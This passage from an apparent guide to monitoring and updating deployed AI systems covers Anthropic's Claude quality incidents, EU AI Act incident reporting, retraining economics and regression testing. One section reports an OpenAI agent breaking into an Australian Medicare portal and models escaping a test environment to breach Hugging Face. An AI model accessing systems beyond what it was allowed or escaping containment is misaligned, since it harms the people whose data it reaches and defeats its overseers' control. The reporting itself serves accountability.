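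Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not tell their reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

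An overall test can miss such a fault. In a hypothetical system, suppose 5% of replies normally fail, but 15% of misrouted replies do. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 5.08%. Detecting that increase would take about 460,000 graded replies, by the sample-size formula used earlier for audits. If 16% of requests are misrouted, it would take about 1,300. But if engineers graded the misrouted replies separately, about 50 would be enough. Engineers should therefore break down both test results and complaints by server group, version and platform.

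User reports prompted the investigation and helped to isolate the faults. Reports about Opus 3 led directly to the rollback on 12 September. Anthropic promised tests that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, continuous quality tests on live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

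### Three product changes at Anthropic in 2026

The following spring, Claude Code got worse for different reasons. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the product around the model caused the decline. The changes did not affect companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | Began | Symptoms | Reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
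| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April, after 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 10 April, after 15 days |
| A prompt line limiting the length of text | 16 April | Worse code | 20 April, after 4 days |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium in March. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and in internal tests medium effort seemed much faster and only slightly less capable. Users disagreed with the change. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so it eventually made high the default again.

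The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes this also used up customers' allowances faster. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault from staff, who took more than a week to find the cause.

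The prompt line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line. The 3% comes from a single evaluation, so it does not measure how much worse the tool was for its users.

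Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first. It credits the solution to users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

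Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, and to run broad tests on each model for every change to the prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get a waiting period and a gradual release.

### What the two cases have in common

Both times, three faults affected different users on different dates, which made the decline look random. Early complaints also looked like ordinary grumbling, and the tests did not reproduce the conditions users experienced. All three changes in 2026 were meant to save time or shorten the output, and two of the faults in 2025 involved performance shortcuts. An organisation should therefore test a change that makes its system faster or cheaper as carefully as it tests a new model.

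The promises made in 2025 did not prevent the failures in 2026, and continuous tests on the model servers might not have helped, because the later faults were in the product built on top of those servers. The insurer should test its assistant through the same app and settings that claimants use, including conversations that someone leaves and resumes an hour later.

Customers also objected to how Anthropic responded. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, was glad Anthropic was addressing the problem but said "a month to get this out is crummy".

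Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and pointed to its detailed postmortem. It had also told users inside the product about the lower reasoning effort. But the postmortem appeared on 23 April, about seven weeks after the investigation began. An earlier warning, even without an explanation, would have let customers check their code more carefully or pause automated work.

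### Whom to tell, and when

A supplier can warn its customers before it knows the cause. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on its status page, said only that the company was investigating a possible problem and that three services were affected. An insurer that rented the model could have sent more claims to adjusters until the next notice.

People who lost money or received a wrong decision need enough information to put it right. If the insurer finds that a fault caused underpayments, it should contact those claimants and pay them without waiting for complaints. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), someone affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. This right is more limited because it helps only people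 who already suspect that something went wrong.

Suppliers must report the worst failures to authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines for suppliers of high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives separate deadlines for suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

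| Incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest dates allowed for reporting. Under Article 73, a supplier must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a link is reasonably likely. The time limits run from when the supplier or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. While investigating, the supplier may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has told the authorities, which is another reason to save a copy early.

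The law firm Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. These are reportable only if they lead to serious harm, so a typical rise in the insurer's error rate would not qualify. The Commission had still not published the final guidance in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

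Like the duty to monitor, Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin. Reports will normally go to national authorities. They will usually go to the EU's AI Office instead when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### The Medicare portal breach

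An incident in Australia shows how long notification can take. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

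Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

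The government then lost more time because the email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The complaint quoted in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) is about OpenAI's delay, but a named contact and a telephone call would have shortened the government's delay too.

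OpenAI was quicker to acknowledge another incident that summer, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, whereas Services Australia started investigating the Medicare case only after OpenAI's email, so it depended on OpenAI to report what OpenAI's agent had done.

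A legal deadline of five days from 12 August might have helped, since it would have ended on 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. But in July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU rules but that future incidents may not be. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

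### How well monitoring works

There is little evidence that monitoring tools help organisations find and repair faults. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 monitoring approaches and tools and found tests in live production for only nine, eight of them in academic publications. Most of the sources with no formal evaluation are websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One company, Sentry, advertises 20 to 30% faster resolution of incidents.

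Most existing evaluations use a fixed dataset to test whether a monitor detects known failures. They usually measure the monitor's accuracy or speed, and rarely whether staff made better decisions or the organisation lost less money. Only two are user studies. Concept drift, a change in what the inputs imply, receives the least attention, and only two sources include monitoring for it. A buyer could therefore choose a well-reviewed tool that would miss the fraudsters who imitate the insurer's safe claims.

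This does not show that the tools fail. Companies may be keeping good results private, and an experiment that left some live systems unmonitored could be dangerous. But the insurer can't rely on published evidence to estimate how quickly its own staff would find a fault.

### Rehearsing with planted faults

To find out, the insurer can plant a fault and time the response. Netflix's Chaos Monkey does something similar by shutting down servers. A fault in the data or the prompt is a harder test because nothing crashes.

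The insurer might send 500 invented claims with missing histories through its live monitoring, while blocking any payments on them. The staff watching the system do not know about the exercise, but one senior person does and can stop it in a real emergency. The planner records when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when staff contained it, and when a check confirmed the repair.

| Invented planted fault | Time until noticed | Time until contained | Time until repaired |
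|---|---|---|---|
| One group of servers fails | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Claims histories go missing | 9 days | 9 days | 12 days |
| The assistant's prompt loses an exclusion | Not noticed in 30 days | | |

An average of the detection times would leave out the worst result, the fault that nobody noticed. The insurer should list each fault separately and estimate what the delay in detecting it would cost. If the missing histories caused $12,000 of extra errors a week, a nine-day delay would cost about $15,400.

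All times should be measured from when the fault began. By that measure, Anthropic took 30 days to deploy its fix for misrouted requests in 2025. Measured from the start of the investigation in late August, the fix would appear to have taken only about a week.

Planted faults can also show whether a test works. If the working assistant and one whose prompt is missing an exclusion get the same score on the insurer's 200 test questions, the insurer needs better questions. Past incidents are a useful source of faults to plant. After the 2026 case, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble. The reviewer found the bug in how old reasoning was deleted when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6. That result covers one known bug, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raised false alarms.

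Staff may also learn to recognise faults they have practised, so the insurer should keep adding new kinds. Even if staff caught all ten of ten planted faults, they might still miss up to about a quarter of similar faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real faults may be harder to find, since nobody chose them in advance.

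## Deciding when to update and securing the data, people and money

If fraudsters have adopted a new method and every data feed is working, the insurer's model needs newer examples. An organisation can update a model on a fixed schedule, after an alarm, or whenever it expects the gain to exceed the cost. A schedule is easy to plan and staff, but it may lead to updates the model doesn't need. Updating after an alarm avoids those, but it works only if the alarm goes off in time. Weighing gain against cost makes the most sense in principle, but both are hard to estimate.

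### When an update pays for itself

Suppose an update needs 5,000 newly labelled claims at $8 each and $20,000 of engineering and testing, for a total of $60,000. If it lowers the error rate from 3% back to 2%, it recovers $12,000 a week and pays for itself in five weeks, provided the gain lasts that long. If the fraudsters changed their method again after four weeks, the insurer would have recovered only $48,000.

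Losses can also grow gradually. Suppose a freshly updated model loses nothing at first, and its weekly loss then grows by $500 each week. Let C be the cost of an update, a the weekly growth in the loss, and T the number of weeks between updates. The losses between two updates add up to aT²/2, so the average cost per week is:

C/T + aT/2

Setting the derivative, −C/T² + a/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

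T = √(2C/a) = √(2 × 60,000 / 500) ≈ 15.5 weeks

| Weeks between updates | Updates, per week | Growing losses, per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $15,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| 10 | $6,000 | $2,500 | $8,500 |
| 15.5 | $3,870 | $3,880 | $7,750 |
| 26 | $2,310 | $6,500 | $8,810 |
| 52 | $1,150 | $13,000 | $14,150 |

The insurer needs only a rough estimate of a. If the loss actually grew by $1,000 a week, it would be best to update every 11 weeks, but staying with 15.5 weeks would cost only 6% more.

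The formula assumes that the loss grows steadily, that every update costs the same and brings the model fully up to date, removing the whole loss, and that the insurer will use the system indefinitely. If a new model is already four weeks out of date at release, it starts with a loss of $2,000 a week, which adds $2,000 to the average weekly cost but leaves the best interval unchanged. The system's retirement date matters more. A model that is 15.5 weeks old loses $7,750 a week more than a fresh one, so an update at that point takes nearly eight weeks to pay for itself. If the insurer will retire the system sooner than that, it should skip the update.

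Steady growth is the weakest of these assumptions, because some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested performed well for about a year and then failed sharply. The formula also ignores the risk that an update makes the system worse.

When decline is this slow, a scheduled update comes sooner than one triggered by an alarm. By the scheduled update at 15.5 weeks, the loss has reached $7,750 a week, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.65%. The insurer could in theory wait for an alarm set at that rate instead, but even if the error rate jumped straight to 2.65%, detecting it would take about 3,200 audits, or 16 weeks at 200 a week.

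### What experiments on retraining have found

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining in response to an alarm, in 3,933 simulated runs on synthetic data, network-intrusion records and loans from the company LendingClub. Each policy could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times. One retrained at even intervals, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy on the synthetic data after it began to change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

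| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly did best when the change was sudden or gradual. The threshold policy did best under recurring change, but its lead was not statistically significant. It used at least two-thirds of its allowance responding to noise before the data had changed, while ADWIN often missed gradual change. ADWIN did especially badly on a payment-fraud dataset that Dasari considered but left out of the main study, where it used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Many of the inputs in that dataset had shifted, but the model had not consistently got worse.

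The schedule succeeded partly because the test was designed with the change halfway through, when the schedule still had about half its retrainings left. An organisation that can pay for an extra update in an emergency would suffer less from early false alarms.

Dasari also tested models that learned from every case as it arrived. None of the 54 comparisons then showed a difference large enough to matter, even against never retraining. But these were simple linear models that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. Lenders and insurers often wait a year or more for that answer, so this method would not suit them. Slow releases can also prevent scheduled retraining. When retraining and release took 520 steps and a new model was due every 500, half of the planned retrainings never happened.

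The best policy depends partly on the price of an update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) expresses that price as a number of prediction errors. By that measure, the insurer's $60,000 update costs as much as 300 wrong payments. The paper tests a cautious policy that retrains the model only if a detector has found a change, enough correct answers have arrived and performance has measurably fallen. Otherwise it alerts staff, and it can also restore the previous model.

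When a retraining cost the same as one error, retraining regularly or after every alarm gave the best results on all 13 data streams. When it cost as much as 100 errors or more, no policy was consistently best. At the insurer's price of 300 errors, the cautious policy clearly beat all three alternatives (regular retraining, retraining after every alarm and doing nothing) on only four of the 13 streams, three of them partly synthetic. It did worse than plain retraining on a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, a fault it was meant to handle.

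*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts the errors of the current model and of possible new ones, allows for uncertainty in the forecasts, and retrains if that seems likely to lower the combined cost of errors and retraining. It achieved the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low and 0.1 times when it was high. A method that retrained on an ADWIN alarm did so about once in both cases, because the alarm does not depend on cost.

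They also prove an upper limit on the number of worthwhile updates over T periods, starting from a newly trained model:

T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of an update divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong, and L is the largest possible difference in error rate between one period's model and the next. The insurer's α is 60,000 / (6,000 × 200), or 0.05. Its L is 500 / 1,200,000, or about 0.0004, so the square root is about 11. The limit rules out another update if the insurer will retire the system less than 12 weeks after the last one. It does not apply to a model that is already several weeks old. Over a full year it allows 41 updates, so it is little help for a system that will stay in use for a long time.

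A good update policy can't make up for a poor model. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. Compared with a fixed schedule, the program cut the computing time spent on updates by 88% and improved the model's score, but the model was barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 51%. The number of updates also depended heavily on the measure used to reward the program, rising from about 8 to 169 when the measure was overall accuracy instead of F1, a score that gives more weight to finding the rare delays.

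Some systems need few updates. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) cites earlier work in which updating forecasting models less often did not reduce their accuracy. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that the cost of keeping an old model depends on the cases it receives. For example, an insurer can delay updating its fraud model if fraud has changed only in boat insurance and the insurer gets three boat claims a month.

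For the insurer, a reasonable plan is to review the model about once a quarter, skip the update if the expected gain is too small, and set money aside for an extra update after a sudden decline.

### What to arrange before launch

An insurer that decides to update its system may find that it has deleted the data it needs. Alenezi therefore treats data access rights, freshness and retention as requirements to settle before building the system, along with a budget for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, which often take most of the effort. NIST's crosswalk lists the titles of ISO/IEC 42001's controls on data, resources and suppliers, which make a convenient checklist.

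| Subject of the control | Invented insurer's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Acquisition of data | Permission to reuse claims for training |
| Data provenance | Each input as the model received it, with the model's version, the decision and the eventual outcome |
| Quality of data | Trained labellers, and a second opinion on difficult claims |
| Data preparation | Written steps for cleaning the data, and a test set that nobody may use for training |
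| Tools and computing | Enough computing time to rebuild the current model and train a new one |
| Human resources | At least two people who can carry out an update |
| Suppliers | Contract rights to data, labels and help with updates |

Labelling may take longer than training. At ten minutes a claim, 5,000 labels take about 830 hours, or a month's work for five adjusters. The weekly audits also produce 3,100 labels in 15.5 weeks, and using these for training would save nearly $25,000 per update. But the insurer couldn't then use the same claims to test the new model, because a model tends to do better on cases it was trained on.

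The insurer has to compromise on how long it keeps data. If it deletes a claim's inputs after 90 days and discovers after a year that the claim was fraudulent, it can't train the model on that case. Keeping everything forever would expose claimants to leaks, and EU data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The insurer could keep the fields that the model used for 18 months and delete conversations with the assistant much sooner.

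Asking for permission later is possible but awkward. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train its models on their conversations, which it had generally not done before. If they agreed, it would keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered new and resumed conversations but not those of business customers. The permission switch was on by default, so anyone who accepted the notice without reading it gave permission. An organisation that wants informed consent should leave the switch off by default, though it will then get less data. People with sensitive problems may also be more likely to refuse, which would leave too few conversations like theirs in the training data.

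If a supplier holds the model, the insurer needs these rights in its contract. Lugo and Davis found that US defence purchasing guidance gives weak or no direction on managing training data and tracing how a model was made. They argue that buyers should care as much about data quality, origin and licences as about code. The insurer's contract should let it export its claims, corrections and labels in a usable format, and specify whether the supplier may use them to train models for competitors. The contract should also set a price and a deadline for updates, and let the insurer run its own test set without showing it to the supplier. An insurer that owns 5,000 good labels can take them to another supplier, which gives it some bargaining power.

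### How a running system distorts its own data

Data from a running system are attractive for retraining because they are recent and come from real cases, but the system has already influenced which outcomes the organisation sees, and sometimes the outcomes themselves.

A lender only learns whether people repay if it approves their loans. Suppose it approves 100 of 1,000 self-employed applicants, the ones whose documents most impressed its staff, and 5% of them default. If 20% of all 1,000 would have defaulted, a model retrained on the approved loans will underestimate the risk of self-employed applicants in general. And if the lender wrongly refuses everyone in some group, it will never get the repayment data it needs to correct the mistake. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and accept some extra defaults in exchange for the information.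 The insurer's random audits similarly provide information about claims that nobody would otherwise check.

Labels can also be copies of the model's own output. If the insurer's database records every automatic payment as an honest claim, 120 wrong payments a week enter the training data as correct ones. After 15.5 weeks there are 1,860, and a retrained model will learn to approve more claims like these. Labellers, like auditors, should therefore work without seeing the model's scores.

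*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies what happens when a model's outputs become part of later training data. Retraining can make the model more useful but also amplify its biases. The amplification is smaller if the model stays calibrated and its outputs vary as real cases do. For example, suppose that 70% of insurance claims of a certain ambiguous kind are for storm damage and the rest are for leaks. A model that always picks the more likely label will record all of them as storm damage, and its successor will learn that such claims are never for leaks. A model that chose "storm" 70% of the time would preserve the true proportions, though it would get more individual claims wrong.

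Finally, as with sepsis warnings, a system's advice may change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a family doctor sees a score that puts a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission at 40%, and the doctor's extra care halves that risk. A new model trained on the results will put similar patients at 20%. If it replaces the old score, the doctor may stop giving the extra care, and the risk will return to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem in general terms. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that it arose with a Scottish score, because doctors could already see the third version while its developers were building the fourth.

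An alarm that automatically starts retraining is risky in such cases. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while causing harm, and that getting worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. Retraining could then remove the signals that helped. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this danger among the unsolved problems of updating.

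### Repeated updates that amplify errors

A model's mistakes can also change outcomes in ways that make the mistakes look correct. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) raises this possibility for intensive care. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may move the patient from treatment to palliative care. The patient could then die as a result, and the hospital would record the prediction as correct.

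Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied how the problem grows over repeated updates. In their simulation, a patient who would have died is always recorded as having died. A patient who would have lived is recorded as having died only if the model wrongly predicts death and that error changes the outcome, which it does with probability p. They usually set p to 1, the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death.

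The false labels can add up quickly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model also predicts death for 10% of the other 900. In the worst case, the hospital records 190 deaths, 90 of them caused by the model, and the next version learns from all 190. The model's predictions for those 90 patients appear correct in the hospital's records, so ordinary monitoring would not reveal the problem. A trial that hides the predictions from doctors wouldn't reveal it either, because the model's mistakes would have no effect.

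Adam, Chang and colleagues used about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset, to simulate yearly updates up to 2019. A threshold chosen only for its initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who would have lived. A stricter threshold wrongly flagged 9% and gave better results on average after 2002. When false alarms were common, complex neural networks deteriorated more than simple ones, probably because they could fit the false labels more closely.

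Simulated human checks limited the model's deterioration more than a stricter threshold did, even though both cases began with about the same number of false labels. The model deteriorated less with 20% false alarms, half of which changed the outcome, than with 10% false alarms, all of which changed it. A stricter threshold removes only borderline mistakes, whereas the simulated checks caught mistakes of every kind.

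The worst case is far from normal practice, because doctors do not give palliative care to every patient a model flags. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a later simulation study of more ordinary use. The performance of models that guide care fell severely after retraining, even when doctors used the predictions fairly little. One model could also spoil the data for another. For example, a model that helps prevent sepsis will also change how many patients develop kidney failure.

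The most reassuring figures come from CHARTwatch, which has been used since 2020 to predict when patients on a Toronto hospital's medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then simulated retraining. Each retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, but the effects accumulated.

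That result doesn't refute the 2022 paper, because it concerns a different mechanism. At CHARTwatch's hospital, the worry was that correct warnings would prevent the outcomes they predicted. The 2022 paper's definition of error amplification covers only mistakes and explicitly excludes this case. Colacci and colleagues suggest that leaving patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate out of the retraining data may help. But this group also includes all the genuine false alarms, which a new model needs in order to learn not to repeat them. A hospital that plans frequent retraining would do better with a holdout, if it can justify one.

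### Staff, budgets and the case for a simpler system

Rao and colleagues found that cost could put organisations off monitoring altogether. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially for agents that work on long tasks, and the extra cost of human review. They also had trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Another described waiting months for approval to run studies involving people. These remarks help identify what to budget for, but Rao and colleagues give no amounts. They also cite a warning that the computing bill leaves out human labour and other hidden costs.

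Losing staff can make an update impossible even when it is funded. If the only engineer who understands the insurer's model leaves, nobody may know why the training data exclude claims from a certain year. The insurer can check for this risk by asking someone who did not build the model to rebuild it from the stored data and instructions. If that person fails, the insurer should fix the instructions while the original engineer is still there to answer questions.

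The cost of updates also changes what the system is worth. The insurer valued its model at $20,000 a week, but growing losses and updates cost an average of $7,750 a week, leaving about $12,250. A simpler system might be worth more. Suppose a set of written rules could pay only the 4,000 simplest claims, making errors on 2% of them and costing $2,000 a week to run. Updating the rules costs $5,000, and the weekly loss grows by $100 each week.

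| Invented system | Weekly value when up to date | Best interval between updates | Weekly cost of ageing and updates | Average weekly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $20,000 | 15.5 weeks | $7,750 | $12,250 |
| Written rules | $15,330 | 10 weeks | $1,000 | $14,330 |

The model looks better at launch, but the rules are worth more over time. Even if the rules' losses grew as fast as the model's, the rules would still be ahead, at about $13,100 a week. The cost of updating the model affects the comparison more. If the insurer could halve that cost, the model would be worth about $14,500 a week, slightly more than the rules.

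A simpler system also makes the insurer less dependent on a few engineers, because an adjuster can read a rule and see why it has stopped working. Alenezi recommends having rules or a simpler model ready to take over when the main model fails, so the insurer may have to maintain a set of rules even if it chooses a more complex system.

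## Testing and releasing updates, and retiring systems

An update can be as small as one changed number or as large as a new model. The table lists the kinds of update from smallest to largest.

| Update | What changes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score at which the system acts | A change in the cost of errors |
| Recalibration | The conversion of scores into probabilities | Probabilities that are too high or too low throughout |
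| Prompt | The instructions to a language model | A missing rule, or the wrong format or tone |
| Retrieval data | The documents the system can search | Missing or outdated facts |
| Retraining | The model's learned parameters | Patterns that have changed, such as a new kind of fraud |
| New model | The model itself | A lack of ability, or a supplier's withdrawal of the old model |

Automatic payment is worthwhile for the insurer when the chance of error is below about 4.2%. If the average cost of an error rose from $200 to $300, that threshold should fall to about 2.8%. An engineer can change the threshold in minutes, without new data.

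Recalibration corrects the model's probabilities. Suppose fraud doubles from 4% to 8% of claims, but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. The engineer multiplies every claim's odds of fraud by (0.08/0.92) / (0.04/0.96), or about 2.1, which raises a claim scored at 10% to about 19%. Neither changing the threshold nor recalibrating in this way changes how the claims rank, so when fraudsters imitate safe claims, the engineer has to retrain the model.

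For facts that change often, such as a supplier's returns policy, Abbas and colleagues prefer updating documents over retraining a language model. Staff can inspect a document, record its version and replace it, whereas further training can make the model lose abilities. But a document that is outdated or has been tampered with can lead to a wrong answer that looks trustworthy because it comes with a citation.

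The smallest update that addresses the cause is usually best, since it is quicker to test and reverse. A small edit can still do a lot of damage, as Anthropic found when one line in a prompt made Claude Code worse. Badagi and colleagues advise storing prompts by version and retesting them whenever the model changes.

### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose the insurer tests a new version on 1,000 claims with known answers.

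| Invented test | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 925 | 25 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **All claims** | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the new version fails on 25 claims that the old one got right. Adjusters have learned where the old version tends to fail, and they check those claims more carefully. They have not learned to do this for the 25 claims, which make up most of the new version's errors.

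Researchers call these cases negative flips. Some report them as a share of all cases (2.5% here) and others as a share of the cases the old version got right (2.6%). The two figures differ more when the old version was less accurate.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested successive releases of open-weight language models for negative flips, which are problems the old release solved and the new one got wrong. On one programming test, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them, or at least 8% in every case. On a school arithmetic problem, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 7,425, but Qwen3 answered 2,925. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so these rates may not apply to the best current models.

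Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a comparison of the probabilities the two models gave to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best for every update. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but this means paying to run both. Their comparisons also need access to the models' internals, which a customer renting a model rarely has.

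A developer can also reduce regressions during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the usual methods: combining several models, training the new model to imitate the old one, and capping the rate of negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that have to learn new categories. New categories crowd the old ones, so a small shift can cause a negative flip. During training, they added a bonus to the new categories' scores, which forced the model to separate the old categories more clearly, and they removed the bonus once training was over. The model also learned from both the old version and a new one trained in the ordinary way.

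On ImageNet, a standard image collection, this cut negative flips from 9.15% of old-category images to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error (32.76% against 32.88%). A variant cut them slightly further, to 6.02%, but raised overall error to 34.12%. Even then, about one image in 17 went from right to wrong. The insurer will therefore have to read its 25 regressions and decide whether they are acceptable. Small overpayments might be, but wrongly refusing 25 disabled claimants would not.

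### Releasing an update in stages

The insurer starts with fixed tests and sets the pass mark before seeing any results. The tests should include cases that the new version must get right, such as those that check for the faults behind past incidents, so that a version with a dangerous failure cannot pass on a good average score.

Next, the new version runs alongside the old one in what engineers call shadow mode. Both score every claim, but only the old version's decisions count. Suppose they disagree on 300 of a week's 10,000 claims. The new version would pay 150 claims that the old one refers to adjusters, and 12 of those payments would be wrong. The old version pays the other 150, 30 of them wrongly, and the new one would refer them all. The new version would therefore make 18 fewer wrong payments, which lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.7%. Adjusters can establish this by checking only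 the 300 disagreements. By the sample-size formula used earlier, random audits would need about 12,800 payments to detect an improvement this small.

Shadow mode cannot show how people will react. Because the claimant never sees the new version's reply, nobody learns what they would have asked next. Engineers also have to block the new version's tools, or it might book a second plumber for the same job.

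A canary release applies the update to a small share of real traffic. At 5%, the new version makes 300 automatic payments a week, and adjusters audit every one, which takes 50 hours and costs $2,500. The last column of the table shows what the insurer would have lost if it had instead released the update to all traffic and audited its usual 200 payments a week.

| Invented rise in errors | Audits needed | Time in the canary | Cost of extra errors in the canary | Cost after a full release |
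|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 116 | 2.7 days | $930 | $28,000 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 9 days | $1,600 | $47,000 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 4.7 weeks | $2,800 | $84,000 |

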